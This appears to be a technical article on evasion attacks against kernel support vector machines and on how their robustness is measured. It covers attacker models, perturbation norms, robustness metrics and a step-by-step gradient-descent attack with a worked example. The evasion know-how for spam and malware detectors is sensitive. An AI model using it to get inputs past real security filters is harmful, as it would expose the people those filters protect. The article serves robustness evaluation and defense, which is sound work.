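# Evasion attacks on kernel support vector machines and how their robustness is evaluated

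## Kernel support vector machines and evasion attacks

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. A kernel SVM scores a new input by its similarity to examples kept from training. Each similarity has a positive or negative weight, and the sign of the weighted total determines the class. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

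Spammers change their messages to evade filters. When a filter learns from past email that "cheap" is typical of spam, the spammer starts writing "che4p", and the filter's designers retrain it on the new spelling. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives this example and also describes the history of image spam. In 2006 spammers began to hide their text inside attached images. Designers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both defenses, and researchers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but it is debatable whether these classifiers were the cause, because image spam also took more time and bandwidth to send.

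The usual test of a classifier is its accuracy on examples held back from training. That test assumes that the data in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, and an adversary breaks the assumption on purpose. The adversary has constraints too, because a spam message must still sell something and a malicious file must still run. Hence the element of similarity in the standard definition: for NIST (2025), the US standards agency, an adversarial example resembles the original sample by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, known as poisoning.)

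### From a flat boundary to a kernel

An SVM receives each input as a vector x of numbers, such as word counts or pixel brightnesses. Each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate in the security papers. The simplest SVM is linear. Its decision function is

g(x) = w·x + b,

where training sets the weights w and the offset b. The decision boundary is the set of points where g(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more.

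Many hyperplanes may separate the same two groups of examples. The SVM takes the one whose distance to the nearest training example, the margin, is largest. If one scales w and b so that g equals +1 or −1 at the nearest examples, the margin is 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the smallest w. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the usual "soft-margin" SVM lets some examples violate the margin at a price:

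minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the margin. It is zero for an example on or beyond the margin on its correct side, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but still on the correct side of the boundary, and above 1 for one that the SVM misclassifies. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack. A large C makes training fit the examples closely, and a small C allows more violations to get a wider margin.

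The same problem has a second form, the dual, with one unknown αᵢ for each training example in place of one weight for each feature:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ, subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Its solution gives back the weights as w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Most examples lie safely beyond the margin and end up with αᵢ = 0, so one could delete them without moving the boundary. The rest are the support vectors. C now appears as a cap on the pull of any single example, and the examples that violate the margin sit at that cap. (Biggio and colleagues reserve "support vector" for examples exactly on the margin and call the violators error vectors; the wider usage is more common.)

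In the dual, the training inputs appear only inside inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. One can therefore replace the inner product with a kernel, a function k(x, z) that equals an inner product φ(x)·φ(z) in some other space, and never compute φ at all. Take inputs with two features and the kernel (x·z)². Multiplied out, it is the inner product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expression in z. A flat boundary in those three coordinates can be a circle in the original two. With a kernel in place, the decision function becomes

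g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

This is the function that an attacker of a kernel SVM has to push across zero.

The attacker edits x in the input space, but the SVM maximised its margin in the kernel feature space, which contains φ(x). (Security papers often use "feature space" to mean the space of word counts, which is the input space here.) A wide margin in kernel feature space does not by itself mean that an attacker must make a large edit to x. The attacker also cannot reach every point of kernel feature space, because most of its points are not the image of any input.

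### Kernels and their widths

The linear kernel is the inner product x·z. The polynomial kernel is (x·z + c)ᵖ, which adds products of up to p features. The kernels that matter most here depend only on the straight-line distance r = ‖x − z‖ between two inputs. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel is exp(−γr²), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−r/σ). Some authors, including Biggio and colleagues, instead build a Laplacian kernel on the sum of absolute differences.

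The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels both belong to the Matérn family, which has a length scale σ and a smoothness parameter ν. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to compare kernels of different smoothness. At ν = 1/2 it gives the Laplacian kernel, and as ν goes to infinity it approaches the Gaussian with γ = 1/(2σ²). The formulas for intermediate values of ν are less familiar, so the table also gives the similarity that each kernel assigns to two inputs at three distances.

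| Kernel | Formula | r = 0.1σ | r = σ | r = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian (ν = 1/2) | exp(−r/σ) | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3r/σ) exp(−√3r/σ) | 0.987 | 0.483 | 0.034 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | (1 + √5r/σ + 5r²/3σ²) exp(−√5r/σ) | 0.992 | 0.524 | 0.028 |
| Gaussian (ν → ∞) | exp(−r²/2σ²) | 0.995 | 0.607 | 0.011 |

The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at distance zero and a long tail. The Gaussian kernel is flat near zero, so a tiny edit to an input barely changes its similarity to a nearby training example, but that similarity drops quickly as the distance grows.

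The length scale matters at least as much as the choice of kernel. For two inputs at distance 1, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.90, γ = 1 gives 0.37, and γ = 10 gives 0.00005. A large γ (equivalently, a small σ) makes the kernel narrow, so each support vector affects only nearby inputs, and g(x) approaches the constant b far from all of them. With a wide kernel, many support vectors contribute everywhere and the boundary is smoother. Halving σ multiplies γ by four, which matters when comparing papers that use different symbols.

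The Gaussian kernel also shows how distances in input space and feature space differ. The squared distance between φ(x) and φ(z) is 2 − 2k(x, z), so it never exceeds 2 however far apart the inputs are. If the kernel is narrow, even a small change to an input produces most of that maximum distance.

SVMs belong to a broader class called kernel machines, which have a decision function of the form Σ cᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, sometimes without the offset b. Kernel machines differ in the loss that training minimises. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)), which equals the slack introduced earlier. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared difference between g(xᵢ) and the label, so it can be trained by solving a system of linear equations. Kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yᵢg(xᵢ))), which shrinks as an example moves further to its correct side but never reaches zero.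 Neither of these two has the SVM's sparsity, so in general every training example keeps some weight. An attacker can evade all of these machines in much the same way, because an evasion attack works on the trained decision function and doesn't depend on how it was trained.

An SVM separates only two classes, so a task with more classes needs several SVMs. The one-vs-one scheme, which Yadav and colleagues use for their SVMs, trains a classifier for every pair of classes (45 for ten digits) and predicts the class with the most votes. The one-vs-rest scheme trains one classifier per class to separate it from all the others, and predicts the class with the highest score.

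### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A classifier's security can only be judged against a specified attacker. Biggio and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and turn this description into an optimisation problem that a designer can solve before a real attacker does.

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to get a malicious input past a system that otherwise keeps working normally. The attacker may want to get one particular email through, or any spam at all. With more than two classes, the attacker may also want one particular wrong label or be content with any wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this choice error specificity. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker drives g(x) as low as the permitted changes allow. If the attacker stopped as soon as g(x) fell below zero, the designer could undo the attack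 by moving the threshold slightly.

An attacker may know any of five things: the training data, the features that the system extracts from an input, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the classifier's answers, which serve as feedback. With "perfect knowledge", the attacker can compute g directly. With "limited knowledge", in their experiments, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the trained model. Such an attacker collects similar data, labels them with the target's answers where possible, and trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, on which to prepare the attack. Most current papers distinguish only between white-box attacks, which use full access to the trained model, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs or a surrogate. NIST includes a grey-box range between the two.

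The argument for assuming that an attacker has perfect knowledge is that a system which is safe only while its details stay secret fails badly once they leak. Biggio and Roli add that almost no attacker knows nothing about the system. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and someone who attacks a malware detector must at least know what kind of edit could affect it. For example, inserting code that never runs will not affect a detector that analyzes how a program behaves.

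Capability covers which features the attacker can alter, in which direction and by how much. PDF files are a good example of how lopsided this can be. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. If a detector counts keywords in the file, the attacker can therefore raise the counts but not lower them. For an original input x⁰, the whole model comes down to one line:

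minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε and any limits that the application imposes.

Here d measures the size of the change and ε is the attack budget, which Biggio and colleagues write as d_max. An attacker without access to the model minimises a surrogate model's decision function instead.

### What a budget permits

Nearly all work on kernel machines measures the change δ = x − x⁰ with one of three norms, which permit quite different edits.

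The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features. It suits attacks in which each alteration adds to the attacker's effort. With keyword counts, an ℓ1 budget of 10 allows ten inserted keywords, whether ten different ones or the same one ten times. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, regard it as a natural edit distance for spam and allow each feature its own weight, so that deleting the web address the spammer is promoting can count for more than deleting an ordinary word. On images, the budget limits the total change in brightness. In one demonstration on 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 pixels by about six levels each.

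The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one feature. A limit of 8/255, which Yadav and colleagues use in some of their training runs, lets an attack change every pixel of an image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Such an attack produces a faint texture over the whole picture but cannot blot out a single spot.

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, and lies between the other two. An ℓ2 budget allows many small changes or a few larger ones. A budget in one norm is not equivalent to the same number in another. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 at every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 0.88, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.88 would also let the attacker change a single pixel by 224/255. A claim that a classifier withstands attacks "up to 0.1" cannot be interpreted without the norm and the scale of the data.

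None of the three norms measures how much a change affects meaning, so a small ℓ1 change can ruin a message and a reader may not notice a large one. The norms are popular partly because they are easy to compute with. For spam or malware, the limits that the application places on changes may matter more than the budget.

### Early attacks, 2002 to 2013

The main calculation in the first attacks on kernel SVMs came from medical imaging. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2002), Golland wanted to know what differences a classifier had found when it separated schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure. Golland's method computes, for any input, the small change that moves it towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. In kernel feature space, the ideal move is along the weight vector w, but usually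 no input corresponds to it. Golland therefore looked for the small input change that deviates least from that direction in feature space. For linear and Gaussian kernels, this is the gradient of the decision function, the direction in which the function changes fastest. The medical researchers could then see the differences between the groups drawn on the surface of the hippocampus.

Security researchers meanwhile started from linear spam filters. Biggio and Roli date the field to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, who worked out the best strategy for an adversary with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this assumption unrealistic and let the attacker only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. If features can take any value, the attacker first finds two inputs that differ in a single feature but receive different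 labels, which reveals the sign of that feature's weight. The attacker then varies the other features one at a time to measure their weights relative to the first, and changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it. When features merely record whether a word is present, even finding out which words matter can be computationally intractable. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that, if all changes carry the same penalty, an attacker can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a reasonable number of queries.

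Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 English words to choose from, the median successful attack added or removed 23 words against the naive Bayes filter and 10 against the maximum entropy filter. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000 but required changing a few more words. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attack never found a first word that mattered, and the medians exclude those runs. Sending even 10,000 test messages to prepare one spam email would be conspicuous, though Lowd and Meek had designed the procedure to be easy to analyze, not to minimize queries.

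Nelson and colleagues extended the idea in a 2010 preprint, published as a journal article in 2012, to "convex-inducing" classifiers. These split the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their attacker keeps two bounds on the size of the smallest change that evades the classifier, one too small to succeed and one known to suffice, and uses queries to narrow the gap between them. This avoids reconstructing the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries. The method covers linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal data, but not kernel SVMs in general, because a Gaussian kernel can split either class into separate pieces, and then neither region is convex.

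Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) closed this gap in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and posted online four years later. Using a technique they credited to Golland, they started from a malicious input and followed the gradient of the decision function g downhill, which requires g to be differentiable but not convex. They showed that the method evades kernel SVMs and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. Similar findings about deep image classifiers drew far more attention from 2014, prompting Biggio and Roli to point out that the field was already ten years old.

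### Renewed interest in kernel machines

Most attacks and defences since then have concerned neural networks, but researchers have returned to kernel machines for two reasons. The theoretical reason is that a neural network behaves approximately like a kernel machine with a particular kernel under certain conditions, notably when its layers are very wide, so studying kernel machines may help researchers explain neural networks.

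The other is performance on tabular data, such as a bank's or a hospital's records. An ordinary kernel treats every direction of the input space alike. Recursive feature machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn which directions most affect the output. They train a kernel machine and average the outer products of its gradients over the training examples. They then use the resulting matrix to stretch the input space along those directions, and train again. *xRFM* (2025), by Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues, combines such machines with a decision tree that divides the data among them, and reports accuracy on tabular data equal to or better than that of the best existing methods. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) lists further uses of recursive feature machines, including recovering incomplete matrices and steering concepts inside language models.

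These results concern accuracy on unaltered data, and an accurate method can still fail against an adversary. Yadav and colleagues found that the robustness of kernel machines had received comparatively little attention. They set out to test whether some classes of model, including kernel machines, are inherently harder to attack than neural networks.

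## How robustness is measured

Researchers use several scores to compare how hard classifiers are to attack, and the ranking can depend on which score they use. In the formulas below, f(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, y is the correct class, and δ is the attacker's change to the input.

### Success rate and perturbation size

The simplest score is the attack success rate. An experimenter takes n inputs that the classifier gets right, runs an attack on each for at most T steps, and reports

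success rate = (number of inputs where the attack reaches f(x + δ) ≠ y within T steps) / n.

The step limit can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the classifier does. In the digit demonstration by Biggio and colleagues, each step changes the image by 10 grey levels in total, so the attack needs 500 steps to use its full budget of 5,000. If they had stopped it after 100 steps, it could have changed the image by at most 1,000 grey levels, even with a larger stated budget. Attacks also differ in speed. In SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for an open-source testing library, two versions of gradient descent evade the same SVM from the same starting point, but one calculates the gradient 6 times and the other 39 times. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was too slow to succeed within the step limit.

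Papers also define success differently. In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) require their attacker to make the model give a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, which is harder than causing a wrong answer at any confidence.

The success rate also leaves out the mistakes a classifier makes without any attack. Suppose one classifier gets 98% of inputs right and an attack succeeds on half of those, which leaves 49% correct. Another gets 80% right and the attack succeeds on 40% of those, which leaves 48%. The attack succeeds less often against the second classifier, but the second classifier still gives fewer correct answers under attack.

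Mean perturbation size is the average of ‖δ‖ over the successful attacks. It makes sense only for an attack that searches for the smallest change that evades the classifier. The attack by Biggio and colleagues doesn't stop at the decision boundary and usually uses the whole budget, so the average would mostly reflect the budget the experimenter chose.

### Error rates as the budget grows

Biggio and colleagues summarize an attack with a security evaluation curve. For their PDF malware detectors, they fix the threshold τ at which 0.5% of legitimate files cause a false alarm. Then, for each budget ε, they plot

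missed detections(ε) = share of malicious files with g(x*) < τ,

where x* is the file after the best attack found within the budget. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary rate of missed detections, and they continue the curve up to 50 added keywords. The more secure the detector, the more slowly the curve rises. Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because a detector could otherwise look secure simply by flagging almost everything.

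The threshold in this experiment depends on very few files, though. The data consist of 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDFs, and each test set holds half of the total, including about 250 legitimate files. Since 0.5% of 250 is roughly one file, the threshold is noisy. Biggio and colleagues average over five random splits, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

Most recent papers report robust accuracy instead. Yadav and colleagues define it as

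ra(ε) = 1 − P(there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y),

and estimate the probability P by the share of test inputs on which an attack finds such a δ. Because δ = 0 is allowed, ordinary mistakes count as failures, and ra(0) is the clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Robust accuracy treats all classes alike, which makes it poorly suited to malware detection, since hardly anyone edits a harmless file to make it look malicious. It can also make a useless classifier look robust. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 50% at every perturbation budget, so robust accuracy means little without the clean accuracy beside it.

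### The smallest successful change

A finer measure gives each input its own number, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

ε̂(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Bisection over the budget can estimate ε̂, the smallest budget at which an attack on a given input succeeds. Suppose the attack fails with a budget close to 0 and succeeds with 0.4. The experimenter then tries 0.2. If the attack succeeds at 0.2, the experimenter tries 0.1, and if it fails at 0.1, 0.15. Each attempt halves the remaining interval, so ten attempts narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If ε̂ were known exactly for every input, robust accuracy at any budget would be the share of inputs with ε̂ above that budget.

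Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds with one budget also succeeds with any larger one. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, but an attack may still fail to find a change that works. One of the attacks that Yadav and colleagues use takes steps of ε/10, where ε is the budget, so a larger budget makes the steps longer, and they can jump over a small region of misclassified inputs. Keeping the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation found at any budget is safer.

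Yadav and colleagues run bisection on top of an automated attack and divide one model's ε̂ by another's for the same input. Their main comparison uses 388 images of clothing that all the models classify correctly. This keeps differences in clean accuracy out of the comparison, but it also excludes every image that at least one model misclassifies, and those may well be closest to a boundary.

### How two classifiers can swap places

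Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, both correctly classify the same five images, each with 784 pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest change that makes each classifier wrong, measured in two norms.

| Image | A, ℓ2 | B, ℓ2 | A, ℓ∞ | B, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
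| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, B has a robust accuracy of 100% and A only 60%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.4, A still has 60% but B has dropped to 20%. A paper that reports only one of these budgets can make either classifier look more robust, depending on which budget it reports. In the ℓ∞ norm, B never leads, and with a budget of 0.06 A has 80% and B has 40%. This could happen if A were sensitive to large changes in a few pixels, which can fit within a small ℓ2 budget, and B to faint changes spread over the whole image.

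If an experimenter attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.4 and averages the size of the successful changes, the attack succeeds against A on images 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.5, and against B on images 1 to 4, with a mean of 1.13. B appears more than twice as robust, although it fails on twice as many images, because the average leaves out the images on which A did best. Over all five images, the means are 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B. The median handles failed attacks better because it doesn't require their exact values. B's median is 1.2, and A's is above 1.4.

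### Upper and lower estimates

The table was based on known smallest changes, but in practice an attack has to search for them. Anyone can check a successful attack by giving the changed input to the classifier, whereas a failed attack shows only that this search found nothing. The attack may have taken too few steps, used the wrong step length, or followed useless gradients even though adversarial examples exist nearby (gradient masking). Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, and the ε̂ from bisection is at least as large as the true value.

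A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within the budget alters the classifier's answer. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 650 of 1,000 inputs correctly classified and certificates cover 400 of those 650, robust accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is between 40% and 65%. The other 250 are undecided because the attack failed on them but no certificate covers them.

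Biggio and colleagues write that an attacker with perfect knowledge gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. An attacker who knows less about the system can't do more damage than the best attack available to one who knows everything. But the bound requires finding that best attack, which gradient descent does not guarantee for a kernel SVM.

### A protocol for kernel SVMs

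A kernel SVM has few settings, so a paper can report them all: the kernel, its width, C, and the scale of the data. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the equivalent γ by 65,025. Some papers replace C with a regularization constant λ. Meyers and colleagues use a version that caps each support vector's weight at 1/(2nλ), where n is the number of training examples. A larger λ therefore corresponds to a smaller C, and the same λ corresponds to a smaller C when the training set grows.

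The experimenter should also choose the settings by a rule stated in advance. Yadav and colleagues try eight length scales and seven regularization strengths for their SVMs and attack the model with the highest clean accuracy on validation data. This shows how robust an SVM is when its designer wasn't thinking about attacks, but a slightly less accurate model with a different length scale may resist them much better. To isolate the effect of the kernel's smoothness, they instead fix the length scale and regularization strength and accept models whose clean accuracy is only close to the best. Both rules are reasonable, but it would not be reasonable to choose settings by robust accuracy on the test inputs.

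The number of attacked inputs limits how small a difference in robustness one can detect. If the attack fails on half of 100 inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 3. Meyers and colleagues attack 100 inputs, which is enough to show that a model is badly vulnerable but not to rank two similarly robust ones.

They handle the attack's own settings more carefully. One can't know how strong an attack is against a model before trying it, so they run every combination from a grid of step sizes, budgets, batch sizes and iteration limits in parallel. Kernel SVMs take little enough computation to make this practical. They report that an attack's running time did not predict its effectiveness, which depended more on the step size and the total distance allowed. Running a badly tuned attack for longer therefore doesn't replace testing many combinations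 of settings.

Because g is not convex, it also makes sense to restart the attack from several random points within the budget and to use more than one kind of attack. Yadav and colleagues use a projected gradient attack with 100 fixed-size steps and AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, and report the lower of the two robust accuracies. They add a black-box attack to check for gradient masking. Repeating the ℓ2 attacks with different random seeds made almost no difference. Counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it could give a tighter estimate from the same runs. For example, if two attacks each leave 60% of inputs intact but break entirely different ones, only 20% remain intact under both, while the lower of the two robust accuracies is still 60%.

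More attacks of the same type may all miss the same adversarial examples. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because they expect kernel machines to have a smooth surface that attacks can follow.

An attack budget can be too large to test robustness. The SecML tutorial trains a Gaussian-kernel SVM on three clusters of points in a plane, with both coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cross-validation picks C = 0.1 and γ = 100, and the SVM classifies 99 of 100 test points correctly. The tutorial calls it highly vulnerable because an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is enough for evasion. But the tutorial's security evaluation curve continues to a budget of 1, and the cluster centres are only about half a unit apart. An attacker with that budget can move a point into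 the middle of another cluster, where the new label is arguably right, so the far end of the curve doesn't measure robustness.

### Valid inputs and the CaFA method

An adversarial example must also be an input that could exist. For images, clipping each pixel to its permitted range is enough. For the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues allow only whole-number increases in keyword counts and cap each count at 100, close to the 95th percentile in their data. An experimenter who rounds fractional counts after an attack has to test the rounded file again, because rounding can undo the evasion.

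Tabular data are harder because a record mixes continuous numbers, whole numbers and categories, and its columns depend on one another. For these data, Yadav and colleagues use the Cost-aware Feasible Attack (CaFA), which Ben-Tov and colleagues introduced in 2024 for neural networks. CaFA searches for a change δ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong, the cost of δ is at most ε, and x + δ obeys a set of rules T.

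CaFA first assembles the rules. Some are structural, such as the type and range of each column, and come from how the designers built the features. Others are "denial constraints", which forbid certain combinations of values across a pair of records. For example, one might forbid two people with the same qualification from having different numbers of years of schooling. Denial constraints are hard to write by hand, so CaFA mines them from the data. It then perturbs the record with a version of projected gradient descent that treats each column according to its type. Finally, it checks the result with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the record breaks a rule, CaFA lets some of the columns change and looks for values that comply.

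Rules can only shrink the set of permitted changes, so an evaluation that ignores them makes a classifier look weaker than it is. Mined rules can make it look stronger than it is, because a pattern may hold throughout the training data by coincidence, and CaFA would then rule out a change that a real attacker could make. Yadav and colleagues apply the method to census, phishing and bank-marketing data with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. The kernel models they test are kernel ridge regression and recursive feature machines, not SVMs.

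### Software

Biggio's laboratory released the SecML library as open source in August 2019, as Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) report in *secml*. It can attack SVMs trained with scikit-learn, the standard Python package for such models, and draws security evaluation curves. However, SecML is ageing and is still marked as alpha software at version 0.15.6. It lists support only for Python 3.6 to 3.8, and the index Ecosyste.ms shows the last change to its code in June 2025.

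The same laboratory now also offers SecML-Torch (version 1.4) for models written in PyTorch. It includes attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and it can combine several attacks input by input. Using it on a kernel SVM would require rewriting the decision function in PyTorch, which takes only a few lines of code once the support vectors and weights are known.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts scikit-learn SVMs directly and has many more attacks, including AutoPGD and several that need no gradients. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists its latest version as 1.20.1, from July 2025. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in versions up to 1.20.1, in which a component that loads models for robustness tests can execute malicious code hidden in a model file.

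## The gradient-descent attack on a kernel SVM

Most of the white-box attacks in these libraries rely on the gradient of the decision function. The gradient ∇g(x) is a vector that lists how fast g rises at x as each feature increases. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

so an attacker who wants to lower g moves against the gradient, recomputes it at the new point, and moves again. For a kernel SVM, anyone who knows the support vectors and their weights can write the gradient as a short formula.

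### Pushes and pulls from the support vectors

The offset b is constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The rest is a sum with one term for each support vector:

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ).

Only the attacked input x varies, because the support vectors xᵢ are fixed once training ends. With the linear kernel x·xᵢ, the gradient of each kernel term is xᵢ, and the weighted sum of these gradients is the weight vector w. Since w is the same at every point, the best direction for the attacker never changes. The polynomial kernel (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ has the gradient p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹xᵢ, which also points along xᵢ, but its size depends on x.

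The gradient of the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) is the kernel multiplied by −2γ(x − xᵢ), the gradient of its exponent. The vector x − xᵢ points from the support vector to the attacked input. Each gradient-descent step is therefore a sum of movements directly away from each malicious support vector (yᵢ = +1) and directly towards each legitimate one (yᵢ = −1).

For the other kernels that depend only on the distance r = ‖x − xᵢ‖, each support vector's contribution to the gradient also lies along the line through x and xᵢ. The kernels differ in how the size of that contribution varies with r.

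| Kernel | Gradient of k(x, xᵢ) | Force is strongest at |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | −(1/σ) exp(−r/σ) (x − xᵢ)/r | r close to 0 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | −(3/σ²) exp(−√3r/σ) (x − xᵢ) | r = 0.58σ |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | −(5/3σ²)(1 + √5r/σ) exp(−√5r/σ) (x − xᵢ) | r = 0.72σ |
| Gaussian | −2γ exp(−γr²) (x − xᵢ) | r = σ |

A Gaussian support vector with weight 1 and σ = 1 contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.10 at distance 0.1, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.03 at distance 3. It therefore has little effect on the gradient at inputs very close to it or far away. A Laplacian support vector contributes most to the gradient at the inputs nearest to it. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at r = 0, so its gradient doesn't exist there, and an attacker can leave out that term.

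If the Laplacian kernel uses the ℓ1 distance instead, its gradient is −(1/σ)k(x, xᵢ) sign(x − xᵢ), where the sign applies to each feature separately. Each support vector then pushes or pulls equally hard on every feature in which it differs from x, whether the difference is large or small. (The formula that Biggio and colleagues print for this case has x − xᵢ where the sign should be, apparently by mistake.)

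These forces don't always point towards the boundary. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) shows descent paths that move away from the boundary when the Gaussian kernel is very narrow.

### The algorithm

The attacker has to lower g(x) as far as the budget ε allows. Features usually have limits too, and Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, writes them into the problem as a lower and an upper bound for each one. The basic algorithm of Biggio and colleagues starts at the original input x⁰ and repeats the following steps:

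1. Compute ∇g at the current point and divide it by its length, which leaves only its direction.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is outside the budget or the feature bounds, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop if g has hardly fallen since the previous round.

Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the attack from slowing down where the slope is gentle. But the attack then can't take steps shorter than t, so it may jump back and forth across a minimum when it gets close.

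Step 3 is called projection. With an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the change x − x⁰ until its length is ε. With an ℓ∞ budget, it caps each feature's change at ε. With an ℓ1 budget, it shrinks every feature's change by the same amount, stopping at zero. The attacker can then clip each feature to its bounds. Since x⁰ obeys the bounds, clipping never moves a feature further from its original value, so the result still fits the budget.

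Biggio and colleagues print the stopping rule with its subtraction reversed. Their rule ends the attack when the new value of the objective minus the old one is below a small positive number. Any step that lowers the objective makes this difference negative, so the attack would stop after the first such step. An implementation should subtract the new value from the old one.

The algorithm finds the best possible attack on a linear SVM if the steps are small enough. For a curved decision function, it may stop at a local minimum, a point from which every small move raises g. That point may still be on the malicious side of the boundary, even though adversarial examples exist elsewhere within the budget.

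### A worked example

Take an SVM with two features, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.5 (so σ = 1), and no offset. It has one malicious support vector at (1, 0) and one legitimate support vector at (−1, 0), each with weight 1. Its decision function is

g(x) = exp(−0.5‖x − (1, 0)‖²) − exp(−0.5‖x − (−1, 0)‖²).

The boundary is the vertical line through the origin, where the two support vectors are equally far away. The attacker starts from the malicious input (1.1, 0), where g = 0.995 − 0.110 = 0.885. The gradient's first component is −0.995 × 0.1 + 0.110 × 2.1 = 0.132. The second is zero because the input and both support vectors lie on the horizontal axis. The attacker therefore moves left, against the gradient, in steps of 0.3, as shown in the table.

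| Step | Position | g | Force from (1, 0) | Force from (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, 0) | 0.885 | 0.100 right | 0.232 left |
| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.782 | 0.196 left | 0.356 left |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.558 | 0.441 left | 0.487 left |
| 3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.239 | 0.581 left | 0.584 left |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.121 | 0.601 left | 0.600 left |

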